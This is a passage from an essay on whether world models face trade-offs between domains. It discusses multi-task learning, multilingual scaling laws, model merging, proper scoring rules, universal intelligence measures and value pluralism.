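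Conflicting gradients alone do not show that a trade-off exists. Suppose a network has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two tasks with losses $x^2$ and $(x-2y)^2$. At $x = y = 1$, lowering $x$ reduces the first loss and raises the second. But both losses are zero at $x = y = 0$, so the network can get both tasks exactly right.

If $y$ is fixed at 1 and training changes only $x$, the losses become $x^2$ and $(x-2)^2$. The first is lowest when $x$ is 0 and the second when $x$ is 2, so the network has to compromise. The gradients at the starting point don't show this difference, because they pull $x$ in the same two directions in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the network has another parameter that can resolve the conflict.

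Researchers have designed many training methods to deal with conflicting gradients. Some remove the conflicting part of each gradient before taking a step, and one treats each step as a bargain between the tasks. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared such methods with simply adding up the losses. Simple addition did as well or better on popular tests when combined with the standard techniques for stabilising ordinary training. They suggest that many of the other methods help partly by stopping the network from fitting its training examples too closely, which has little to do with conflict between tasks.

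Adding up Dreamer's losses without weighting them worked badly because one loss was a hundred times as large as another. This is a problem of scale, so Dreamer isn't a real counterexample. Ma and colleagues compared their rescaling with three more elaborate weighting methods, including the bargaining method, and the rescaling worked best.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, asked when a trade-off would remain even if training worked perfectly. They studied a linear network in which a shared layer passes $q$ numbers to $k$ tasks, and each task combines those numbers in its own way. If $q$ is at least $k$, every task can reach its lowest possible training loss at the same time, so the Pareto frontier is a single point. If $q$ is smaller than $k$, the tasks compete for the shared layer.

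Suppose such a network receives the rainfall in Oslo and in Nairobi and has to reproduce both figures, but its shared layer can pass on only one number. Assume the two figures are unrelated and each is scaled to have a variance of 1. If the network passes on the figure for Oslo, its average squared error is 0 for Oslo and 1 for Nairobi. An equal blend of the two gives an error of 0.5 for each. The two errors always add up to at least 1, so at the frontier, reducing the error for one city raises the error for the other by the same amount.

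If we replaced Nairobi with Bergen, and rainfall in Bergen had a correlation of 0.5 with rainfall in Oslo, an equal blend would leave an error of only 0.25 for each city, because much of what the network keeps about one also applies to the other. If the shared layer could pass on two numbers, both errors would be zero, even if rainfall in the two cities were unrelated.

Hu and colleagues state that the trade-off also disappears in non-linear networks that are wide enough. This is the best theoretical reason to expect fewer trade-offs in larger models, but the result concerns *training* loss. A network can fit all its training examples for two tasks and still do badly on new examples. Earlier work cited by Hu and colleagues found that a narrow shared layer can even be an advantage. One likely reason is that it forces the tasks to use the same features, so each task benefits from the other's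 data.

### What another language costs

The width a network needs depends on its tasks, and networks of ordinary size are too narrow for large collections of languages. Adding languages to a model's training data can make it worse at the ones it already had, an effect called the *curse of multilinguality*. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect as part of a study with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

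Languages are a convenient test because the objective is the same in each one, namely to predict text. Longpre and colleagues fitted this formula for the loss in a single language:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,K^{\phi} N^{-\alpha} + B\,K^{\psi} D_t^{-\beta}$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters, and $D_t$ the amount of training text in the language, counted in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). $L_\infty$ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data were. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term as the amount of text increases.

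The exponents on $K$ separate two effects of adding languages. A positive $\phi$ means that more languages need a bigger model. A negative $\psi$ means that text in one language also helps with others, so each needs less text of its own. The researchers found $\phi = 0.11$ and $\psi = -0.04$. If a developer quadruples the number of languages without changing the model's size or the text per language, the middle term grows by about 16 per cent and the last one shrinks by about 5 per cent.

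The formula also gives the way to add languages that uses the least training compute without losing performance in any of them. To go from $K$ languages to $4K$, the developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Because four times as many languages share that text, each one gets about 32 per cent less than before. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8.

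An alternative would be to train four separate models of the original size, each on a quarter of the languages. Together they would use 4 times the original compute, and one large model uses only about 4 per cent less than that. The difference in size is much greater, since the large model has 1.4 times as many parameters as the original and the four separate models together have 4 times as many. Most of the large model's extra compute comes from training on more text, and only a small part comes from the added parameters.

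In the first section, a technical exchange rate was a number of weather points for a number of language points. These figures show how much model size and text a developer needs to avoid that exchange. A developer without enough of both has to accept a higher loss on at least one objective.

The penalty is also an average over very different languages. To measure how much particular pairs help each other, Longpre and colleagues trained models on two languages in equal parts. They then compared each model with one trained on 42 billion tokens of a single language, and counted how much text the two-language model needed to do as well in that language. If the second language made no difference, the model would need 84 billion tokens, half in each language. Needing fewer means the second language helped, and needing more means it interfered. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest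 from other signs in training.

Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages compared, while Urdu and Pashto showed interference with every other language. How much one language helped another only weakly predicted how much it was helped in return. English lost the most efficiency from multilingual training, which suggests that it gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

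These results support step 2 of the argument, that some objectives compete for capacity, at least for models of this size. They also show that the competition can be mild. Nobody has fitted the same formula to weather and language, which may have much less in common.

### Whether larger models escape the trade-off

In the ATLAS formula, the penalty for extra languages approaches zero as the model grows but never reaches it. Similarly, each new generation of large language models has tended to beat the previous one at mathematics, programming and translation at once. But comparing generations, like comparing the large and small networks in the previous section, doesn't show that any one model could improve at programming without getting worse at something else.

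In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which suggests why domains might compete less as models grow. It holds that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when one has learned from images and another from text. If all domains draw on one underlying picture of the world, a model needs to store that picture only once. Huh and colleagues compared which items each network represents as close neighbours, and found more agreement between vision models and language models as the language models improved.

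The ATLAS results suggest some caution about the idea that models learn a common picture of the world. Spanish and Urdu speakers describe the same world, so a model that relied on such a picture should transfer what it learns fairly easily between any two languages. Longpre and colleagues found that transfer depended heavily on whether two languages share a writing system, more than on whether they belong to the same family. They take this to mean that much of the benefit comes from surface features, such as shared pieces of words. Their transfer tests used models with 2 billion parameters, and larger models may share more. Even if networks all represented the world in the same way, that would not show how much of it a single network can represent.

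Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, expect specialized AI systems to keep outperforming general ones. They argue that a system that divides limited energy among many tasks will lose to one that concentrates it on a few. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made great advances in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built and trained it for that one problem. They doubt that an AI that also folded laundry could match it. They accept that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat those that rely on expert knowledge. But they think that even a system designed with little knowledge of proteins would do better if it worked only on proteins.

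AlphaFold shows that a specialist can be very good, but nobody compared it with a generalist of the same size and training budget. Goldfeder and colleagues report no experiments, and they allow an exception for a generalist that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different tasks to different modules. The modular Atari agent, which works this way, came close to the performance of 26 specialists with half their storage. This exception makes their claim hard to test, because anyone can describe a successful generalist as a collection of specialists, even if its user still has one system that does many things well.

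Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and say that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Hassabis and Musk may be right about what a brain could learn in principle, but the trade-off concerns how many things a system can do well at the same time, within its limits.

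Multilingual experiments by Longpre and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. They trained a multilingual model further on a single language and compared it with a model of the same size trained from scratch on that language alone. The multilingual model was better at first, but the other model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They do not explain why this happens later for some languages than others, and they note that starting from a different multilingual model would change the timing.

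Model merging comes closer still to holding capacity fixed. Developers take two networks with the same structure but different skills and combine their parameters into one network of the same size. In the simplest version, the merged parameters are a weighted average:

$$\theta(x) = x\theta_1 + (1-x)\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the original networks, and $x$ is a number between 0 and 1. In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) used this method and more flexible ones to merge a model trained to follow instructions with a model trained for mathematics. They did this with Qwen models of 4 billion parameters and Llama models of 8 billion.

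In the plotted Qwen run, some merged models scored higher on both tests than either original model, so the originals were not on the Pareto frontier for a network of that size. In the Llama run, no merged model matched both the instruction specialist at following instructions and the mathematics specialist at mathematics, so some trade-off remained.

Each plot shows a single run, and the scores may overstate the merged models' performance because they come from the same test questions that guided the search. The Llama result also doesn't prove that a network with 8 billion parameters is too small for both skills, because merging can produce only the networks its formula allows from the two originals, and further training might find better ones.

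The researchers' search method also affected how severe the trade-off looked. They compared choosing merging settings at random with a guided search that used earlier results to pick the next setting. They measured each set of merged models by the area of score combinations that at least one model in the set could match or beat. On new test questions, with the most successful merging method for the two Llama models, the guided search covered an area 50% larger than the random search did. Random search alone would have made the trade-off look harsher than it was.

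### Room in the network and room in the budget

Objectives can also compete outside the network. A company has limited training data, computing time and staff, and resources it puts into programming can't go to poetry. Its next model may then be better at programming and worse at poetry, even though the network had plenty of room for both. Test scores alone wouldn't show whether the cause was the company's allocation of resources or a shortage of capacity in the network.

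In the multilingual model that Longpre and colleagues started from, for example, English made up 5 per cent of the training text, and each of the other languages they compared made up 1.4 per cent. Its developers chose that split, and others could have chosen a different one without adding parameters. Research on trade-offs is subject to the same kind of limit. Ma and colleagues tested their method on only six of the 50 tasks in one collection of robot problems, citing limited computing resources.

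A developer could find out which kind of competition is happening by keeping all the programming text in the training data, adding more poetry, and paying for the extra computing time. If the poetry score rises and the programming score stays the same, the network had spare capacity and the earlier trade-off came from the computing budget. If the programming score falls, the two are competing inside the network, and the developer can then check whether a larger network or better-chosen weights would remove the conflict.

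Scale affects the two kinds of competition differently. A larger network has more capacity for the objectives to share, but each training step takes more compute, so the same amount of compute covers fewer steps. Under the ATLAS formula, quadrupling the number of languages requires only 1.4 times the parameters but 3.8 times the compute. Even a company that could build a network large enough for every objective would have to decide what to train it on first.

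## Whether a single score can rank world models

A company deciding what to train on first would find the choice easier if it could put every domain on one scale. Such a scale exists for prediction error, because engineers can score both a rain forecast and a guess at the next word of a sentence in bits.

### Bits of prediction error

Suppose a model gives probabilities for what will happen next, and the outcome that occurs is one to which it gave probability $p$. Its *log loss* on that prediction is

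$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

Log loss is 1 bit when a model gave the true outcome a probability of 1/2, 2 bits when it gave 1/4 and about 10 bits when it gave 1/1,000. It is zero when the model was certain and right. The formula uses only the probability given to the true outcome, so it works for rain, words, video frames and share prices. A good compression program that uses the model's predictions can shrink a record of the outcomes to about as many bits as the model's total log loss.

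Log loss rewards honest forecasts. If the chance of rain is 70 per cent, a forecast of 70 per cent has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, while a forecast of 90 per cent has an expected loss of 1.10. Every forecast other than 70 per cent does worse on average. A score with this property is called *proper*.

It also avoids the units problem with adding raw test scores, where marking one test out of 200 points changed the winner. Scoring temperature forecasts to the tenth of a degree instead of the whole degree adds about the same number of bits to every model's loss, so the gaps between models stay about the same.

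Log loss therefore gives weather and language a common unit of measurement. To rank models, though, someone still has to combine the losses from different domains, and the usual way is to average over all the predictions in a test set. Here are two hypothetical models, with their losses in bits per prediction:

| | Domain A | Domain B | Average, 90% A and 10% B | Average, 50% A and 50% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
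| Model 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Model 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.46 | 1.70 |

Model 1 does better on the first test set and Model 2 on the second, although neither model has changed. If $a$ is the share of predictions from domain A, the averages are $3 - 2a$ for Model 1 and $2 - 0.6a$ for Model 2. The averages are equal when $a$ is about 0.71, and Model 1 does better when $a$ is higher.

The models tie when domain A has two and a half times the weight of domain B. This matches the technical exchange rate between them, since Model 1 uses 0.4 fewer bits than the other model on each A prediction and 1.0 more on each B prediction. The ratio of the domains' shares acts as the value exchange rate $v$ from the first section, and whoever assembled the test set chose it, perhaps without seeing it as a choice about value.

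Sometimes there is a good reason to use particular shares. A company compressing an archive of a million records, 90 per cent of them from domain A, needs 1.2 million bits with Model 1 and 1.46 million with Model 2. The company cares about storage, so bits are the right measure and the archive's mix of records sets the weights. Few users of a world model are in that position. Even the number of predictions is partly conventional. Dreamer's image loss, for example, added up 12,288 values and its reward loss only one. A weather service that switched from daily to hourly forecasts would put 24 times as many weather predictions into the average.

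### Bits that matter more than others

A model that goes from 50 per cent to certainty saves one bit, whether it is predicting a coin toss or if a flood will reach a town.

In *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, Levinstein (2018) illustrates how accurate information can differ in importance. In his example, Bob writes a Wikipedia article about the history of his front lawn. The article is accurate, but Wikipedia rejects it because nobody needs to know that history. Importance isn't only about practical use, since Wikipedia has articles on quasars and medieval heresies.

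Levinstein discusses a branch of philosophy that measures how good a set of beliefs is by its accuracy. One common measure, the *Brier score*, adds up the squared gaps between probabilities and the truth. It is easy to add weights for importance:

$$\sum_X \lambda(X)\,\bigl(c(X) - w(X)\bigr)^2$$

Here $c(X)$ is the probability given to a claim $X$, $w(X)$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and $\lambda(X)$ is the claim's importance. Lower totals are better. The weighted score is still proper, so a town can make floods count a hundred times as much as coin tosses without rewarding distorted forecasts. But the formula doesn't determine what the weights should be, and Levinstein leaves open whether importance differs from person to person.

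His main objection is that the importance of one claim can depend on whether another is true. Details of Lyndon Johnson's early life are worth knowing because he became president. He almost lost his second bid for the US Senate, and if he had lost, few people would have had a reason to read about his early life.

Weights that vary in this way can make an honest forecast score worse than a dishonest one. Suppose a model forecasts whether the wind will blow from the north, which matters nine times as much on days when a chemical plant leaks. Northerly storms also cause leaks, so the chance of a leak is one half when the wind is from the north and zero otherwise. Errors then have an average weight of 5 on north-wind days and 1 on other days. If the chance of a north wind is 50 per cent and the model forecasts a probability $x$, its expected weighted error is

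$$0.5 \times 5\,(1-x)^2 + 0.5 \times 1\,x^2$$

This is smallest when $x$ is 5/6, so the model gets its best expected score by forecasting about 83 per cent when the real chance is 50 per cent. Weighting log loss in the same way gives the same answer.

Levinstein proves that the problem is general. If a score adds up over claims, varies smoothly and always improves as probabilities move closer to the truth, it can't be proper while letting a claim's importance depend on other facts in this way. A score that doesn't add up over claims might avoid this result, but he notes that nobody knows whether a suitable one exists.

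The town could avoid the distortion by scoring forecasts without these weights and considering importance only when it acts. It would get an undistorted forecast of 50 per cent and could decide that this was high enough for a warning. This works well if the model has the capacity to learn everything. When capacity is scarce, developers have to choose what it learns before anyone acts on its forecasts, so they have to judge importance at that stage too.

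Proper scores can also rank models differently within a single domain. Suppose one model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.65 on each of ten days, and another gives it 0.99 on nine days and 0.01 on the tenth. The first has the lower total log loss, 6.2 bits against 6.8, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The second has the lower total squared error, 0.98 against 1.23. Levinstein, in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the right proper score for an agent depends on the decisions she expects to face. So the choice of log loss as the common unit depends to some extent on what the forecasts are for.

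### Weights from simplicity

Test designers might avoid these choices if mathematics determined the weights. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence this way, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and earns a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head. Almost any task fits this format, including weather forecasting if the environment rewards accurate forecasts.

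The format puts all goals on one scale before any weighting. Legg and Hutter require the total reward in each environment to be at most 1, which keeps the sums finite and avoids a separate setting for how much future rewards count. The same cap therefore applies to perfect play at noughts and crosses and to perfect weather forecasting.

There are infinitely many possible environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but it is a much more complicated explanation. To reward agents that reason in this way, Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight:

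$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

The length of a program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the *reference machine* that runs it. For many purposes this hardly matters, because a program for one machine will run on another if a translator comes first, so changing machines changes every length by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that it also changes the number of errors an ideal predictor makes on a sequence that follows a computable rule by at most a constant.

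But adding a constant to a length multiplies the weight by a constant factor. Suppose one machine needs 10 bits to describe a maze and 20 to describe a card game, while another needs 20 for the maze and 10 for the card game. The maze has 1,024 times the weight of the card game on the first machine and 1/1,024 of it on the second, so the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of about a million.

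Leike and Hutter show how much a score can depend on the choice of reference machine, using AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had designed earlier. AIXI weights environments by simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it exactly, but it gets the highest possible score if the score uses AIXI's own reference machine. A different reference machine can give 99.9 per cent of the total weight to an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

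They also prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, reports a similar result. For any single environment, such as weather forecasting, there is a reference machine on which performance in that environment almost completely determines the score.

An obvious objection is that these machines are contrived. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a practical test by drawing random programs from a simple reference machine, and small changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. Legg and Veness accept that problematic machines exist and describe their result as a single data point in favour of simple ones. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural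 but have no definition of a natural one. They could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine.

Even a natural machine would do little to settle trade-offs between predicting weather and predicting language. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of at most 100 bits of complexity almost completely determine an agent's score, though nearly all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text, and any program that reproduced the atmosphere, or what people write, would surely be much longer. The score would therefore rank two world models almost entirely by how they did in very simple artificial environments.

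The appeal to Occam's razor is also weak because the razor only gives an agent that doesn't know which world it is in a reason to expect a simple one. It doesn't show that success in simple worlds is worth more. A weather service, for example, already knows which planet it has to forecast, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

### Averages of many tests

In practice, people usually compare models by averaging their results on a collection of tests, so the weight of each objective depends on which tests the designers include. Suppose an index has three weather tests and one language test, and each model from the first section scores the same on all tests of one kind. P scores 77.5, Q scores 70 and R scores 52.5. With one weather test and three language tests, R scores 77.5 and P drops to 52.5. With equal numbers of each, Q leads with 70 and the other two tie on 65. Each index has a different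 winner, even though all three use the seemingly neutral rule of giving every test the same weight.

Real tests can also rank models differently. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning, and LMArena, which measures which models people prefer. A model with a higher ARC-AGI score did not necessarily do better on LMArena. The puzzle results also did not carry over reliably to programming, answering questions or extracting information from text. Scores like these go out of date within months, but ranking newer models by a single score will still require deciding how much weight to give puzzles relative to user preference.

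Dhar and colleagues warn that an average changes arbitrarily with the tasks someone happens to sample. They propose measuring *generality* instead. First they arrange tasks by difficulty $h$, which they tie to the resources needed to solve them, and let $\psi(h)$ be the model's success rate at each level. Then they calculate

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar h)^2\, \psi(h)\, dh$$

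where $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks, weighted by how often the model succeeds at them. A model that solves the easier tasks and fails the harder ones has a smaller spread $S$, and so a higher generality, than one whose successes are scattered.

Generality, $\Gamma$, can distinguish two models that have the same average when one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. But $\Gamma$ can't rank models by itself. A model that solved every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder would have a generality of about 3.5. A model that solved every task up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder would have a generality of about 0.11, even though it could do everything the first model could and much more. An evaluator therefore has to combine generality with the level of success, which requires another exchange rate. The evaluator also needs a way to decide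 when a weather task is as difficult as a language task.

### What a common factor measures

Weights can also come from the data. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called $g$. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) explains that researchers disagree about whether $g$ is a real mental capacity or only a useful summary of test results. A similar factor for AI models would give each test a weight without anyone having to judge the test's importance.

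One common method is to find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. With one weather test and one language test, scaled so that their scores have the same spread, this method gives both tests equal weight if their scores are positively correlated, however weakly. Suppose we add a second language test that has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and each language test has a correlation of 0.2 with the weather test. The weather test then gets only 0.45 times the weight of each language test. Its share of the total weight falls from a half to about 18 per cent, although weather forecasts are as useful as before.

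The weights reflect how similar the tests' results are across the models in the sample, which can be very useful for prediction. If two tests almost always give similar results, a developer can save money by running only one of them. But similar results on two language tests are not a reason to care more about language.

A common factor captures improvement shared across tasks, such as the difference between a small network and a large one. It also helps least with the hardest choices, which are between models on the Pareto frontier, where a gain on one objective comes with a loss on another. Across P, Q and R, the correlation between weather and language scores is about −0.97. The same statistical method therefore gives the two scores weights of opposite sign, and the resulting number separates weather specialists from language specialists rather than measuring general ability.

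### Whether intelligence has a natural scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that better statistics wouldn't solve the problem. To build a scale of general intelligence, someone would have to divide mental abilities into types of task, weight each type, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. The formula might include a penalty for doing very badly at something important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that if one such scale rates a system at 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

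Even the first step involves difficult choices. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing and has proved hard to reproduce in computers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no clear reason to put it in the same category as solving verbal puzzles, but leaving it out would exclude a large part of human thought. Human IQ tests don't settle the matter. They say the scores correlate at best with one kind of ability in one species, so a language model with an above-average IQ score may lack the abilities that usually go with that score in people.

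Kelly had made a simpler version of this argument with animals. If intelligence were a single dimension, he argues, we should be able to rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses, squirrels and gorillas. No one has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is much worse than humans at other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

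Oldenburg and colleagues call the opposing view *intelligence realism*, the idea that intelligence is one universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees. They use Legg and Hutter's formula as an example, because adding up results from different environments assumes that those results are comparable. *Pluralists* think there are many kinds of intelligence, each of which makes sense only in its own setting.

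Realists and pluralists read the same evidence differently. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distances and directions they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist can say that ants and humans have different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a route under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that this shared problem exists only in the observer's description. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism has a problem too. If any way of thinking that suits its environment counts as intelligent, almost every surviving species qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

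The choice between P, Q and R doesn't depend on who is right. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realism allows different systems to be best under different resource limits, so it doesn't require a ranking of all systems. Even if realists found a single capacity, and Q had more of it than P, the weather service would still get better forecasts from P. A scale of intelligence therefore wouldn't tell the service which model to use.

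Chilson and Schwitzgebel are probably right that no exact weighting is uniquely correct, but some weightings are still worse than others. An index of general ability that gave noughts and crosses 99 per cent of the weight would be a bad index, and they say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. Sometimes a rough range of weights is enough to choose a model. Q is the best of the original four models for a range of values of $v$, so people who disagree within that range can still agree on Q. People whose weights differ more widely can't settle the matter this way.

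### Better on every count

One mind could be ranked as more intelligent than another without any weights if it were better in every dimension. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, makes this argument in reply to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Felten says that every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better at the position than he is, because each of them beats him at every one of those skills.

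This is domination, the relation that put Q ahead of S, and it refutes Kelly's claim that having many dimensions makes "smarter" meaningless. It does not refute his prediction that no single machine will do everything better than humans, just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. If he is right, Felten's test will continue to leave humans and machines unranked because of limits on what engineers can build, even though the comparison is meaningful.

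Felten's test leaves many pairs unranked, such as two professionals when one hits harder and the other throws further. It also becomes harder to pass as the list of skills gets longer. If two models' scores on $n$ tests were unrelated and there were no ties, the chance of one model beating the other on every test would be $2^{1-n}$, which is one half for two tests and 1 in 512 for ten. Real scores tend to rise together, which makes domination more common than this, but splitting "weather" into rain, wind and temperature for every country would still create many chances for an exception. For example, Q might be worse than S at forecasting wind in Kenya, and then it would no longer dominate S.

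Leike and Hutter prove that if the list includes every environment a computer could produce, no agent dominates any other. Their proof uses the first situation in which two agents act differently. Some environment leads to that situation, then gives one agent full reward forever for its choice and the other none. Another environment does the reverse. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment, even if it acts foolishly in every environment that occurs in practice.

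So Felten's reply works only if there is a limited list of things that count. Baseball has such a list, because the rules and the job of a centre fielder determine which skills are useful. A commenter on his post asked whether anyone understands the components of intelligence that well. For a world model, the list has to come from what people want to use the model for.

### Maps and their uses

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, argues that every compression of the world serves some purpose, because it keeps the information needed for some questions and discards the rest. A subway map, for example, is excellent for getting from Brooklyn to Queens but useless for finding the hills. A world model of limited capacity is a compression of this kind.

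The philosopher Philip Kitcher makes a similar point about science in his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. According to a Carnegie Council review of the same title, he compares how scientists choose what to study with how maps reveal the interests of the societies that make them. In *Science and the Common Good* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino says his main change of view in the book is that he rejects any single standard of scientific significance.

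Accuracy is still not a matter of taste. In *Reply to Helen Longino*, Kitcher (2002) says that there are many systems for representing nature and no coherent ideal of a complete account of it, but that all accurate representations are consistent with one another. Longino wanted a more radical pluralism, in which good accounts of the same thing could conflict. Kitcher answers that scientists usually treat such a conflict as a reason to do more research. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the atom was inconsistent with classical electromagnetism, and physicists looked for a way to revise one or both.

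*Maps, narratives, and abstraction*, a 2008 essay on Understanding Society, distinguishes a map's errors about the world, such as showing the wrong relative sizes of Cleveland and Peoria, from its failures to meet its users' needs. A military planner and a public health official may need different maps of the same region. The same distinction applies to world models. A model that is certain it will rain in Oslo tomorrow is wrong if the day stays dry, whatever anyone wanted the model for. If it has no forecast for Oslo, that is a fault only if its users need one.

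Once the use is fixed, many comparisons become matters of fact. Someone who prefers maps that show hills can still agree that a subway map is better for getting to Queens. Usefulness for getting to Queens is then what philosophers call the *covering value*, the respect in which the two maps are compared. A map or a world model is harder to judge when it has to serve many people with different purposes. Kitcher's ideal for science is a research agenda that the public controls through democratic deliberation, though he says he lacks the empirical knowledge to explain how to reach it. *The Proper Ends of Science*, a response to his book, argues that his account of what science is for ultimately has to rest on moral concepts.

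## What value pluralism says about comparing different kinds of goods

Step 5 is the claim that no fact independent of the chooser determines which compromise is best. Differences in kind between domains support this claim only if the domains have no common measure of value. The main philosophical reason to think that many goods lack a common measure is *value pluralism*, the view that there are several basic values, which don't reduce to one another or to a single deeper value.

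### One value or many

Much of the modern debate goes back to Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin argued that people have many ultimate ends and that these can conflict, so even a well-run society has to give up some of one to get more of another. A government may be right to restrict liberty to reduce inequality. But Berlin thought people still lose some liberty when it does, and that calling the result a different kind of liberty only hides the loss.

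The opposing view, *monism*, is that there is only one ultimate value. If that value is pleasure, then friendship and knowledge are worth having only for the pleasure they bring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), monism is simpler but may miss much of what moral life is like. Pluralists have to explain how their basic values relate and how anyone can compare them.

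Pluralists often appeal to regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that people can reasonably regret what they gave up even when they chose correctly. Someone who takes €30 instead of €20 has nothing to regret, because they gave up only a smaller amount of the same thing. Someone who moves away from an old friend for a better job has lost something that the job doesn't replace. A monist can reply that one basic value comes in many forms, and that people miss the particular form they gave up.

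It isn't always clear whether a theory is monist. Well-being, for example, may be a single good or a collection that includes pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. G. E. Moore thought that all good things share a single property, goodness, in different amounts. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that things are only ever good in some way, so a good fountain pen and a good logic book needn't have anything in common.

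Pluralism also differs from relativism. A pluralist holds that there are several basic values, which doesn't imply that everyone's values are equally correct. A pluralist can think that good forecasts and good translations are valuable in different ways and still think that some balances between them are mistakes.

### Units, trade-offs and rankings

Philosophers use "incommensurable" for at least three claims: that two values have no common unit, that no amount of one makes up for a loss of the other, and that particular options can't be ranked. Step 5 depends on the third claim, which the other two don't imply.

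The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out, the diagonal is still longer than the side. Two quantities can therefore be ranked even if they have no common unit.

Options can also be ranked when one value can't be traded for the other. James Griffin used "trumping" for cases where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. Suppose a hospital always prefers the policy that saves more lives, and considers patients' comfort only when two policies save the same number. No gain in comfort makes up for a lost life, so the hospital has no exchange rate between the two. But it can still rank every pair of policies, much as words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter, and by their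 second only when the first is the same.

Griffin also described a weaker relation, *discontinuity*, where enough of one value outranks any amount of another. A newer edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that this can happen even on a single numerical scale. For example, suppose saving a life is worth 20 points, the first comfort is worth 5, and each further comfort is worth half as much as the one before. The comforts can never add up to more than 10 points, so no number of them outweighs saving a life.

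Options can seem hard to rank even when only one kind of value is involved. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, quote Derek Parfit's example of two painful ordeals, one much longer and the other much more intense. Parfit thought there was no precise truth about which was worse. Both ordeals are bad because they hurt, but pain varies in both length and intensity. A monist can therefore face the same problem as a pluralist, unless the single value ranks every pair of options.

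Even without a general exchange rate, each choice may have a right answer. David Wiggins described values as incommensurable when there is no general way to trade them off across all the situations in which they arise. A hiring committee's values could be incommensurable in this sense, with no formula like the fixed $v$ from the first section, and the committee could still rank every pair of candidates it met.

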